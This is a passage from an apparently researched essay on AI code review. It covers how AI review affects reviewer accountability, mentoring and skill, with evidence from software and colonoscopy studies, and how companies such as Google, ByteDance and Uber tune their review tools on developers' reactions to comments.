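The survey results are more favourable but still fit this account. More respondents said that changes which failed to address their comments had become less common (31%) than said they had become more common (24%). Respondents also reported seeing the same kinds of mistakes less often across pull requests. An agent can act on every comment without the author understanding any of them, so follow-up can improve even if mentoring declines. Interviewees, by contrast, complained of repeated mistakes and badly handled comments. Newman and colleagues suggest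 that this is partly because the interviewees were senior people with heavy review loads, some of whom worked with old code that AI handles poorly.

Reviewers can still learn about the product even if they learn fewer programming techniques. The survey found no clear change in how valuable review is for understanding the codebase. One interviewee called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product" and was therefore reluctant to let his review agent run without him.

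Comments have also become less personal. Some interviewees no longer soften their criticism, because the author's agent will often handle it. Another said that a reviewer who uses AI can attribute a complaint about the code to the AI, and the author can reply that she doesn't know why the AI wrote it that way. This avoids hurt feelings, but neither of them defends a decision.

*Engagement in Code Review* (Alami, Cassee and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 engineers about reviews of their own code, some by other participants and one by ChatGPT. The researchers interviewed 15 of the engineers again. Participants found the AI's feedback less emotionally taxing because it was consistently polite, but its long comments, which sometimes missed the context, took more mental effort to process. When the researchers gave the AI review a clear structure and a narrower scope to suit participants'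 preferences, participants reported less effort and seemed more willing to adopt its suggestions.

### Who feels responsible for the code

A colleague who approves a change usually takes on some responsibility for it. In *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) studied how this happens and how AI affects it. They first interviewed 16 engineers, who said they cared about code quality because of personal standards, professional integrity, pride and reputation.

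The researchers then ran four online focus groups in February 2024, each with five or six people playing roles such as junior developer or team lead. In the first hour, participants discussed their reviews of one another's code and began to describe quality as a shared responsibility. One said that when he approves something, "I'm also on the line". In the second hour, they discussed reviews by ChatGPT. They thought these reviews were good, but several said they couldn't hold a model accountable, so responsibility stayed with the code's author.

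Participants' comments suggest that AI review could make authors check their code either more or less carefully. One said that with an AI reviewer they would be "the only person responsible", while another expected less accountability because "there is no reputation in the game". The study recorded how people felt about reviews, not how good their code was, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

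The setting also limits how far the result applies. The participants were paid to act as a team for two hours, they always discussed the human reviews first, and ChatGPT couldn't see the rest of the codebase. On many real teams, a person still has to approve the change after the AI has commented, so a colleague remains at least formally responsible.

A colleague who reviews the code may not feel very responsible for it if he relies on the AI, while the author relies on him. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described authors who push out whatever the agent produced and expect other people to be "the checks and balances". Another avoids running AI reviews on colleagues' pull requests because doing so would mean taking responsibility for verifying all of the AI's output.

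### Better reviews but no less difficulty keeping up

AI review is now routine at Newman and colleagues' company. Among respondents, 93% had seen a bot's review comments and 82% had used AI for review themselves. Of those who had used it, 80% did so at least half the time.

Most respondents (78%) said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% said it had made them worse, and 68% said it had made them faster. But after relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. If the same people answered both questions, at least 24% reported both better reviews and frequent worry.

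Reviewers can consistently hold both views because they see the valid comments that AI contributed, but not the defects they might have found by searching themselves. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, reviewers with ChatGPT's help reported more issues in total but no more of the seeded defects, so they could reasonably have felt that their reviews had improved. Newman and colleagues' respondents offered helpful strategies for most problems with AI review, such as verbose or inaccurate comments, but none for overreliance.

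AI also hasn't relieved the pressure on reviewers. Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. None of the four measures of how much people used AI for review or saw its comments was associated with less difficulty. People who used AI themselves found it slightly harder to keep up (effect size 0.16).

This doesn't show that AI makes keeping up harder, because the people with the most reviews have the most reason to use AI. One interviewee wrote his own review agent because he could otherwise have spent eight hours a day on reviews. Suppose one developer receives 40 pull requests a week and uses AI, and another receives 10 and doesn't. If AI makes the 40 feel like 30, it has helped the first developer, but he will still report more difficulty than the second.

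To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare people with similar review loads, or give AI tools to only some reviewers. The survey is still evidence that adopting AI review is not enough to deal with the volume, since nearly everyone at this company has encountered it and most still find it harder to keep up than before. The workloads measured at other companies, described earlier, support the same conclusion.

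### Time, fatigue and what developers expected

Before these results, Dorner, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, surveyed 100 developers at SAP, Ericsson, JetBrains, Gradle and a large European bank between December 2024 and November 2025, asking what code review would be like in five years. Almost all expected language models to take an active part in it. Even so, 47% expected to spend more time on review, 30% about the same and 23% less.

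In Newman and colleagues' survey, 34% of developers said they had been allocating more time to review. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on it, compared with about three hours in Dorner and colleagues' survey. The difference doesn't measure growth, because the surveys covered different companies and recruited people differently.

Fifty-three percent have less patience for review, and more time doesn't explain why. One interviewee lost patience for reading line by line after a request to stay in complete control of the AI's work. The matched engineers in Vella and Blincoe's study also reported more strain. The share who said AI had worsened their mental effort, feedback or ability to concentrate rose from 14% to 27% in six months, although 84% of respondents in each survey said it made them more productive. Engineers who had given up on AI tools weren't eligible, so the study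 may understate the strain.

A participant in Dorner and colleagues' survey was also concerned that an author might generate bad code with AI and a reviewer short of time might use the same AI to check it, so neither would catch the mistake. The researchers warn that AI could erode human understanding, accountability and trust, though they present this as their interpretation of where the practice may lead, not as something the survey measured.

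### Review by the author before submission

Newman and colleagues asked developers which changes to review practices they had used or seen, and which two had helped most. The table shows some of these changes. The last column divides the second figure by the first, because people can hardly recommend a change they have never seen.

| Strategy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful | Second figure as share of first |
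|---|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Tell reviewers more about the author's intent | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Document unwritten knowledge about the codebase | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Have management encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% | 59% |
| Require changes to be ready before requesting review | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| Block changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% | 61% |
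| Offer review training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% | 83% |
| Discuss community norms in meetings or messages | 22% | 3% | 14% |

Review by the author received the most votes and also scores high in the last column. Training scores even higher there, but few people had seen it, and anyone who had seen only one or two strategies would presumably have picked them. Discussing norms scores low on both measures, which fits the client team described earlier, whose agreed safeguards lapsed within weeks. These are all opinions about what helped, and nobody measured whether the strategies led reviewers to find more defects.

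Authors can do this first review by reading the change themselves or running an AI reviewer on it. In a separate question about AI strategies, a check by the author or an AI tool before human review again ranked first, and 69% had used or seen it. One engineering manager asks everyone on his team to run the team's review agent before opening a pull request, then runs it again himself to see whether they did. A participant in Alami and colleagues' focus groups also preferred to use ChatGPT for a first review before colleagues see the code.

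GitHub reports, based on interviews with developers, that running its Copilot reviewer before opening a pull request removed many trivial comments and cut back-and-forth by roughly a third. GitHub sells the tool, and the claim is about the amount of discussion, not the number of defects that reached users.

An author can also run an AI review without learning anything about her code, by passing its comments to her coding agent and submitting the agent's fixes unread. The reviewer then gets a tidier change from someone who still can't explain why the code returns null. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors use AI review, but acknowledge that this may not free reviewers to concentrate on design, because authors and reviewers see a change differently.

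The same engineering manager therefore asks his team to write a plan that explains the design and the reasons for it, and to keep the plan with the change. For the discount change, the plan might explain why expired codes return null and list what else uses the function. The reviewer could then question the decision without reconstructing it from the code. But an agent can also write the plan, so the reviewer may still have to ask the author about it to find out whether she understands the change.

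## Whether reviewers lose the skill of judging code

A reviewer who approves the discount change without noticing the invoice bug may have lost the ability to find it, may never have learned how, or may know how but not have looked. People describe all three as losing skill, but they have different causes and remedies.

Suppose that in January a team asks reviewers to find 20 planted defects without AI, then repeats the test a year later on new code of the same difficulty. The table shows invented results that would support each claim.

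| Claim | January | A year later | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| An experienced reviewer has lost an ability | 14 | 10 | A similar colleague who reviewed without AI still finds 14 |
| A newcomer has not acquired the ability | 4 | 7 | A newcomer who learned without AI finds 11 |
| A reviewer has the ability but uses it less | 14 | 14 | In everyday work beside an AI reviewer, he finds 8 of 20 similar defects that the AI misses |

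Only the experienced reviewer whose score falls has been deskilled. The newcomer's score rises, so a before-and-after test would show progress, and the shortfall is visible only in a comparison with someone who learned without AI. The reviewer who still finds 14 when tested needs a reason to look rather than retraining. Rising approval rates on GitHub are compatible with all three claims because they don't measure what reviewers could find without AI.

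### Bainbridge's argument about practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why supervising an automated system can take more skill than doing the work by hand. She wrote mainly about operators of industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But manual skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. An expert who has spent years watching may therefore control the plant like a beginner. When he has to step in, something unusual has probably gone wrong, and handling it takes more skill than usual even though his own skills have declined.

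Bainbridge argued that new operators can't learn how a plant behaves from classroom teaching alone, because they have to act on their knowledge and see whether it works. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

The same reasoning applies to code review. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 defects a year, of which 90 are routine, such as a missing null check, and ten are hard, like the invoice bug. To confirm a routine defect, he opens related files and follows function calls, and the author's reply tells him whether he was right. Then the team adds an AI reviewer that catches 85 of the routine defects, and authors fix them before he looks. He now sees 15 defects a year, ten of them hard. His practice has fallen by 85%, while the share of hard cases has risen from 10% to 67%. He also has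 fewer chances to learn in passing that the invoice module uses the discount function, which is how he knew about the invoice bug.

Whether reviewers lose the skill of judging code depends largely on whether the routine work was useful practice for the hard cases. Correcting names and formatting probably did little to prepare the reviewer for the invoice bug, so a team can hand that work to a tool at little risk. Handing over the work of following function calls is riskier, because reviewers do the same thing in easy and hard cases.

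A reviewer is worse off than a plant operator in that nothing alerts him when the AI misses a defect, whereas an alarm may alert the operator to take over. The reviewer therefore has to be checking already. But he can spend an afternoon working out unfamiliar code, while an operator may have minutes. Reviewers who write their own programs also get practice from doing so, though they get less as coding agents take over the writing.

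Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators so rarely have to intervene. Experiments are needed to find out how quickly a code reviewer's skill would fade.

### Learning a library with and without AI

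In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help interferes with learning. They recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with it. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on debugging, code reading and concepts without using AI.

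The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin describe this as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The text of Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, but its chart shows about 65% for the group without AI. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading, probably because participants without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone.

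Not everyone in the AI group learned less. The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of its members by how they used the assistant. The 12 who relied on it to write or debug their code averaged about 33% on the quiz. The other 12, who asked it for explanations or asked it conceptual questions, averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway. The researchers also divided the patterns of use into low-scoring and high-scoring groups after seeing the scores, which exaggerates the difference.

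The experiment studied how people acquire a skill, so it doesn't show that anyone lost one. Its findings aren't limited to beginners, since more than half the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, and participants without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

The study applies less directly to code review. Participants wrote code, and the groups differed least on reading it, which is most of what a reviewer does. The quiz also came straight after a short task, so it can't show what people would know after months. Even without AI, reviewers don't run into the errors in a colleague's program the way its author does. They probably learned to debug mostly by writing their own code. If so, having a coding agent write their code could weaken their reviewing more than working with an AI reviewer would.

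### Understanding code that an agent wrote

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) covers a situation closer to reviewing AI-authored code. In the study, 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. One group had a coding agent that edited their files and showed them each change. The other had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so those students wrote most of the code themselves. Both groups then answered 12 questions about their own code while seeing only short extracts from it.

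The agent group had built a more accurate game in less time, but scored much lower on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations on average. Within that group, the seven students who accepted changes file by file averaged 78%, and the six who let changes through by typing their next request averaged 62%. The careful students also knew more about web programming beforehand, and these groups are tiny. But even the careful students scored below the average chatbot user, which suggests that people learn less about code by reading an agent's changes than by writing it.

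This test measured how well students knew one program, which Balepur and colleagues distinguish from learning a general skill. The students didn't know that questions would follow, and they weren't responsible for a product that other people used. A reviewer who expected questions and had that responsibility might read more closely.

The study also suggests why a team might not notice a lack of skill. Among chatbot users, students with more background knowledge built better pages. Among agent users, novices did as well as experts although they understood their code less, so a manager who saw only the finished pages could not have told them apart. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that finishing a task in an existing codebase with GitHub Copilot didn't reliably indicate comprehension. Its estimates suggested that Copilot users were better at finding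 what to modify and worse at predicting the effects of a change. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but predicting effects is the skill that the discount change requires.

### Doctors before and after routine AI use

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose an ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who regularly used such a tool performed without it. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

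The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

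The researchers didn't assign doctors to AI at random, so something else may have changed between the two periods. For instance, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but that can't rule out every such difference. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that there were several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

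Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their ability. The researchers' conclusion, as HMP Global Learning Network quotes it, refers to a negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour". A doctor used to waiting for the marker might search less actively when it is off but still be able to search well.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth of any kind) of at least 5 mm.

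| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided rate fell, and suggest that such an effect may fade once the AI is removed. A temporary decline would be better explained by doctors using their skill less than by their losing it. But the Norwegian doctors practised without AI throughout the last phase, and the figures are averages for the whole phase, so some skill could have faded and returned during that time.

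The result offers little reassurance for other reasons too. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may hardly have relied on it, in which case it wouldn't have deprived them of much practice. Their data are compatible with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp after working with the AI to 12% higher odds. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline over three years, but the doctors may have been improving with experience during that time.

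For code review, the method of these studies is more useful than their results. Testing the same people without AI before and after they use it is the right way to look for deskilling. The results are less useful because spotting a growth on a moving image is quick visual work, whereas finding the invoice bug requires reasoning about a file that isn't on the screen. The Polish doctors also still examined some patients without AI, while a reviewer whose team runs an AI reviewer on every pull request may get no unaided practice.

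### What Anthropic's engineers say about their skills

People who supervise coding agents every day also raise Bainbridge's argument. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports the results and describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that may atrophy with heavy use.

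One employee explained how reviewers might lose this skill. Someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of code and documentation that doesn't help solve it, but learns how the system works in the process. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the person learns less about the system. A security engineer described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", and only someone with experience would have recognised the danger. A senior engineer said that early in a career it would take deliberate effort to keep growing instead of accepting whatever the model produced.

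Others disagreed. One was certain their skills were atrophying but thought they "could come back if they ever needed to". Another said testing ideas faster had accelerated their learning. A few occasionally solve a problem without Claude to keep up their skills, much like Bainbridge's operators taking the controls for part of a shift.

These are impressions from employees of Anthropic, which makes the tool. Their answers weren't anonymous, and the company didn't test their skills. More than half of those surveyed also said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, so they were still getting plenty of practice. That may have changed as Claude has taken on more of the work.

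Fiona Fung told Fortune (2026) that work on the Claude Code team had started to feel lonely because everyone was working with agents so much. The team introduced pair-programming lunches, and she says she learns something every time she watches a colleague. These sessions might replace some of the mentoring that reviewers say has declined, though the evidence is again one manager's impression.

### How AI could improve reviewers' judgement

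People can also learn to code while using an AI tool. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had an AI code generator during training wrote code 1.8 times as correct as beginners without one. When both groups then worked without AI, they did about equally well. A week later, the AI group scored slightly higher, although the difference could be due to chance. The training alternated between writing new code, which the AI group did with the generator, and modifying code by hand. The AI group therefore kept practising by hand, which may partly explain why the result looks better than Shen and Tamkin's.

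A reviewer could learn from an AI reviewer in a similar way. If the tool explains that the invoice module can't handle a null discount, he learns of a connection he might never have come across. He will probably remember it better if he then opens the module and checks.

AI may also leave reviewers more time to develop their judgement about design. Some of Anthropic's employees compare the change to the arrival of higher-level programming languages, which let programmers stop managing memory by hand and think about larger questions. One employee added that most engineers lost a deep understanding of memory as a result. That loss was acceptable because the languages handle memory predictably. Reviewers can't yet depend on AI as much, judging by the missed issues that developers reported in Newman and colleagues' survey.

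Most reviewers in that survey said they now concentrate more on design, but nobody has measured whether they have become better at it. If Bainbridge was right that knowledge grows through feedback, spending more time on design isn't enough to improve at it. A developer who uses an agent to try five designs in a week will learn from them only if she finds out how well each one works over time.

### Why a loss of skill could go unnoticed

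No study appears to have followed code reviewers over months of using AI and tested them at intervals without it. Shen and Tamkin tested developers minutes after the task, and Balepur and colleagues tested students in the same session. The study of beginners with a code generator retested them after only a week, and the studies that measured unaided skill over months were of doctors.

Companies' own records are unlikely to show whether reviewers are losing the skill of judging code. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI use show how people apply existing skills far more clearly than how they form new ones. Controlled studies can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper says that nobody is in a position to see whether AI is eroding learning across the workforce. A team whose senior reviewers learned to trace function calls before AI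 arrived could have good results for years while its newer members never learn to do it.

Even a short test without AI is hard to run. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants in the group without AI used it anyway. When the researchers gave a second group stricter warnings, about 25% still did. They then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings to make sure participants weren't using AI.

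## How reviewers and AI tools change each other

As people get used to an AI reviewer, the tool also changes, partly because of how they react to it. Suppose the online shop's AI reviewer posts a comment suggesting that an author replace the number 100 with a named constant. She dismisses it, like others before it, and expects a little less from the next one. The platform records the dismissal. The engineers who maintain the tool later notice that developers reject most comments about constants, so they switch that rule off. The next pull request gets fewer comments, and a larger share of them are useful. The author may then read them with more interest, unless she has already stopped reading the tool's comments.

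Engineers can respond to such reactions by rewriting the model's instructions, adding a filter that removes some comments before anyone sees them, or training the model on comments that people accepted and rejected. If the author ignores a comment without dismissing it, the engineers have to guess whether she disagreed with it or never read it.

*Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "coevolution" for this kind of continuous mutual influence. One of its main examples is the recommender system, where people's choices become training data for an algorithm whose recommendations then affect their next choices. AI code review often has an extra step, in which engineers decide which reviewer reactions count and what to change in the tool. They can stop a loop that is going wrong if they notice it.

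### When reading the comments pays

A developer who ignores an AI reviewer may be making a sensible decision. Suppose checking a comment takes 2 minutes and a valid one saves 10. The tool's precision is the share of its comments that are valid, and reading them pays when:

precision × 10 minutes > 2 minutes

At 30% precision, the average comment takes 2 minutes to read and saves 3, for a net gain of one minute. At 15%, it saves only 1.5 minutes, half a minute less than it takes to read. The break-even point is 20%.

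A developer who has stopped reading a tool's comments won't find out that it has improved. Suppose she read 20 comments in the first few weeks, found three valid ones and gave up. Six months later, 60% of the comments are valid. The average comment would now take her 2 minutes to check and save her 6, so if she gets ten a week, ignoring them loses her 40 minutes a week. A developer who trusts the tool too much can discover her mistake more easily, for example when a suggestion she accepted makes a test fail.

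A few new comments could change her mind. If she gives every comment equal weight, three at 60% precision should bring her running average above 20%. If she had read 100 comments before giving up, with the same 15% valid, she would need about 13 new ones, which would take three months at one comment a week. A long bad start is therefore harder to undo than a short one. Checking an occasional comment from a tool she has given up on would take little effort.

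Companies that built these tools describe similar behaviour. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports on the AI reviewer at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, where analysis and user studies indicated that developers who face many comments tend to ignore all of them, because sorting the good from the bad takes too much effort. Inaccurate comments early on also significantly damaged trust. In the first three weeks tracked, only about a quarter of the tool's comments were correct.

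*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoCommenter, a Google tool that points out where code departs from the company's written guidelines. To protect developers' trust, the team at first showed only comments with a model confidence score of at least 0.98. When they checked several hundred results by hand, about 80% of the predictions below that threshold were also correct, so developers had seen few bad comments but missed many good ones.

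A correct comment isn't always worth reading. When ByteDance surveyed 137 users, 17 complained of correct but unnecessary comments and 15 of incorrect ones. A correct comment that saves no time still takes 2 minutes to check, so the calculation above should use the share of comments worth acting on, which may be much lower than the share that are correct.

### What people do with AI comments

Studies differ widely on how often people act on AI comments. One of the highest figures comes from Beko, a home appliance company. Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Code Review In Practice*, studied three of its software projects, where a tool built on GPT-4 commented on every pull request. Developers had to label each comment before merging. They marked 73.8% of 1,408 AI comments as "Resolved", meaning they had made the suggested change, and another 21.3% as "Won't Fix".

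Under the labelling rule, developers couldn't ignore a comment, and choosing "Resolved" took no more effort than choosing any other label. The researchers acknowledge that some developers may have used it for comments they hadn't acted on. They counted 88 updates to pull requests between the AI's comments and the first human comment, and 69 after that. One update can resolve several comments, but about 1,040 comments labelled "Resolved" is a lot for so few updates.

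Authors' ratings of the reviews didn't match the labels either. The AI's reviews got their highest average rating, 4.04 out of 5, in the project with the smallest share of resolved comments, 55%. They averaged 3.00 in the project where 90% of comments were resolved. There were only 38 ratings in all, so this may be chance. Still, engineers who tuned the tool on ratings could reach the opposite conclusion from those who tuned it on resolved comments.

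The AI left an average of 3.65 comments per pull request, but these didn't clearly replace human comments, which went from 0.31 per pull request to 0.28, a fall that wasn't statistically significant. Two of the projects changed in opposite directions. In one, human comments rose from 0.14 to 0.29 per pull request and pull requests took longer to close. In the other, human comments fell from 0.37 to 0.08 and closing time halved. A developer at Beko feared that reviewers would stop looking because "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". The fall in the second project could mean that reviewers had stopped looking, or that the tool had dealt with the problems they used to mention.

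Open-source developers act on a much smaller share of AI comments than of human ones. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 22,000 comments from 16 AI review tools in 178 GitHub repositories. To compare the tools with human reviewers, they took 4,486 of these comments, from four tools, and used language models to judge whether later edits had addressed each one. Developers addressed between 0.9% and 19.2% of the comments, depending on the tool, compared with 60% of human comments in the same repositories.

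These tools were mostly simple, and many ran models that are now old. About 40% of the comments from the most popular one contained no specific suggestion, so nobody could have addressed them. Its prompt was a short, generic request for a brief review. The best-performing tool used a prompt of more than 400 words and attached its comments to particular lines.

More experienced authors also addressed AI comments less often. Among AI comments that contained a specific suggestion, authors with up to 124 earlier commits (saved sets of changes) in the repository addressed about 16%, while those with more than 1,013 addressed 3.3%. Learned distrust could explain this, but the researchers measured experience by counting commits, not how many AI comments each person had read. Experienced authors may also make fewer of the mistakes these tools can find.

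*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) looked at suggestions that included replacement code in the 278,790 review conversations mentioned earlier. Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of the 25,673 from people.

Developers adopted about as many suggestions from agents (14,600) as from people (14,500), despite the agents' much lower adoption rate. But they rejected roughly 73,400 suggestions from agents, compared with 11,200 from people. If only adopted suggestions were worth reading, the agents' 16.6% adoption rate would fall below the 20% break-even point in the example, and a busy developer would do better to ignore the agents altogether.

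Some suggestions are useful even though nobody adopts them. The researchers sampled 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. In 28.7% of cases the suggestion was wrong, but in 24.0% the developer fixed the same problem differently. Both count as failures if only adoptions are counted. The sample excludes suggestions that nobody answered, though, and between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an agent started ended with the agent's own comment.

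### How companies tune their tools on these reactions

Companies differ in which reactions they record and what they do with them.

| Tool | Reactions recorded | Use |
|---|---|---|
| AutoCommenter (Google) | Thumbs up, thumbs down, and a reviewer's click on "Please fix" | Blocking comments about certain guidelines |
| BitsAI-CR (ByteDance) | Likes and dislikes, and whether the flagged lines later change | Improving or removing review rules |
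| uReview (Uber) | Tone of replies, whether people address comments, and records of agents' steps | Improving the reviews, their speed and their cost |
| Code Quality Score | Thumbs up or down, and written remarks | Training a model that judges review comments |

At Google, only about 10% of AutoCommenter's comments received a click. The team counted thumbs up and "Please fix" as positive reactions, and in early use the positive share levelled off at about 54%. The team then asked 15 developers to assess around 370 of these comments without seeing the original reactions. The assessments revealed 17 guidelines that led to comments nobody could usefully act on. Without those comments, the positive share would have been 66%. The team blocked these guidelines and five similar ones, rewrote the summaries that accompanied frequent comments, and reached its target of 80%.

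The rise from 54% to 66% came from recalculating old reactions without the blocked guidelines, so it didn't require anyone to change their mind about the tool. But developers would have seen fewer annoying comments afterwards, which might well have changed their minds.

Google also filtered out AutoCommenter's comments on lines the author hadn't changed, because developers rarely act on them. These would have made up about 80% of the tool's comments. The filter makes sense for a tool that checks coding guidelines, but if the shop used it on an agent that explores the whole project, it would delete a warning placed in the unedited invoice module.

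AutoCommenter also depends on reviewers because Google trained it on reviewers' comments that linked to a guideline. If reviewers leave guidelines to the tool, they will write fewer such comments, and the next version will have fewer recent examples to learn from. Recent examples matter when the rules change. Google revised its advice on Python imports in early 2022, but AutoCommenter had learned from older reviews and kept enforcing the previous version. Early users complained within days. Retraining would have taken too long, so the team blocked the outdated comments.

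ByteDance relies less on clicks, which are sparse. Each day its staff label a sample of comments as correct or incorrect and use the errors to retrain the model. They also calculate an "Outdated Rate", the share of comments whose flagged lines someone later edits, counting only comments that the people submitting the code have seen. The team considers removing a rule if its comments are correct but its Outdated Rate stays low.

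For code in Go, one of ByteDance's main programming languages, the Outdated Rate stayed near 15% for the first ten weeks and then rose to about 20%. In week 14, the team began removing rules that performed poorly, and by week 18 the rate had reached 26.7%. The equivalent rate for human comments at ByteDance is 35% to 46%. The researchers point out that an edit to a flagged line doesn't prove that the comment caused the edit, but the measure is easy enough to calculate for every rule every week.

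Uber says that engineers who interact with uReview mark 75% of its comments as useful and that developers address more than 65%. *Building uReview* (Bond and Ketkar, 2026), a talk by two of the tool's engineers, describes combining several kinds of developers' reactions because each provides different evidence. For example, a developer might thank the tool but change nothing, or complain but still fix the bug.

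Written remarks can also explain why someone disliked a comment. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) includes a prompt that gives a language model the code change, the AI's comment and the developer's reaction. The model scores the reaction from 0 to 5 for how specifically it identifies a problem, then rewrites it as a one-sentence criticism. These criticisms help train another model to judge review comments. A remark such as "this number is fixed by law and will never change" would teach that model more about named constants than a thumbs down would, but many developers leave no remark.

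Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, found that unfiltered AI comments could be noisy, trivial or wrong, and that this led directly to negative feedback. It added a classifier to improve the comments its tool posts. The company says more than 10,000 people use the tool each month, so a change to the classifier affects many teams at once.

Small teams can revise their tools too. In the GitHub study by Sun and colleagues, 110 of the 178 repositories changed their AI reviewer's configuration after setting it up. Of those, 45.5% adjusted when the tool runs, 22.7% switched to a different model and 19.1% rewrote the instructions. Teams may have made these changes because the comments annoyed them or because a better model had come out.

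### What a rising acceptance rate can hide

An AI reviewer can become less useful while its acceptance rate rises. Suppose it posts 100 comments about style and 100 about design. Developers accept 80 of the style comments, each worth 1 point, and 30 of the design comments, each worth 10. The last column subtracts 1 point per comment for reading time.

| Comments posted | Acceptance rate | Total value | Value after reading costs |
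|---|---|---|---|
| Style and design | 55% | 380 | 180 |
| Style only | 80% | 80 | −20 |
| Design only | 30% | 300 | 200 |

A team that wanted a higher acceptance rate would drop the design comments, which would raise the rate from 55% to 80% but reduce the total value from 380 to 80. After accounting for the effort of reading comments, the team would do best to drop the style comments instead, even though the acceptance rate would fall to 30%.

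The ByteDance figures show how this could happen with real defects. Developers edited the flagged lines after 31.5% of comments about spelling, but after only 11.5% of comments about SQL injection, a flaw that can let an attacker read or alter a database. Removing categories with low edit rates would drop the SQL injection comments and keep the spelling ones. Sun and colleagues don't report removing the SQL injection category, and they also consider whether a rule's comments are correct.

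The edit rate for SQL injection comments means very little because there were so few of them. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 26 such comments, three of which led to an edit. If the true rate were 25%, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing three or fewer edits. Serious defects are often rare, so the most important rules may have the least evidence for or against them. A team could decide in advance not to remove security rules based on acceptance rates alone.

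There is a good argument for removing comments that people reject, even if some are valuable, because developers may not judge style and design comments separately. If 70 rejected design comments make them stop reading anything the tool posts, the team loses all 380 points, and keeping only the style comments would have been better. ByteDance's finding that developers ignore everything when there are too many comments supports this. Whether to drop a noisy but valuable category therefore depends on whether developers' distrust of it spreads to the whole tool. Clearly separating the categories on the page might prevent that.

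The acceptance rate can also rise because people check less carefully. Suppose 60 of 100 comments are correct, and careful developers accept exactly those. After several good months they become less careful and accept 90, including all 60 correct ones. The rate has risen from 60% to 90% although the tool hasn't changed. If the engineers train the next version on accepted comments, a third of the examples will be wrong, and the tool will be trained to repeat the mistakes that developers failed to catch.

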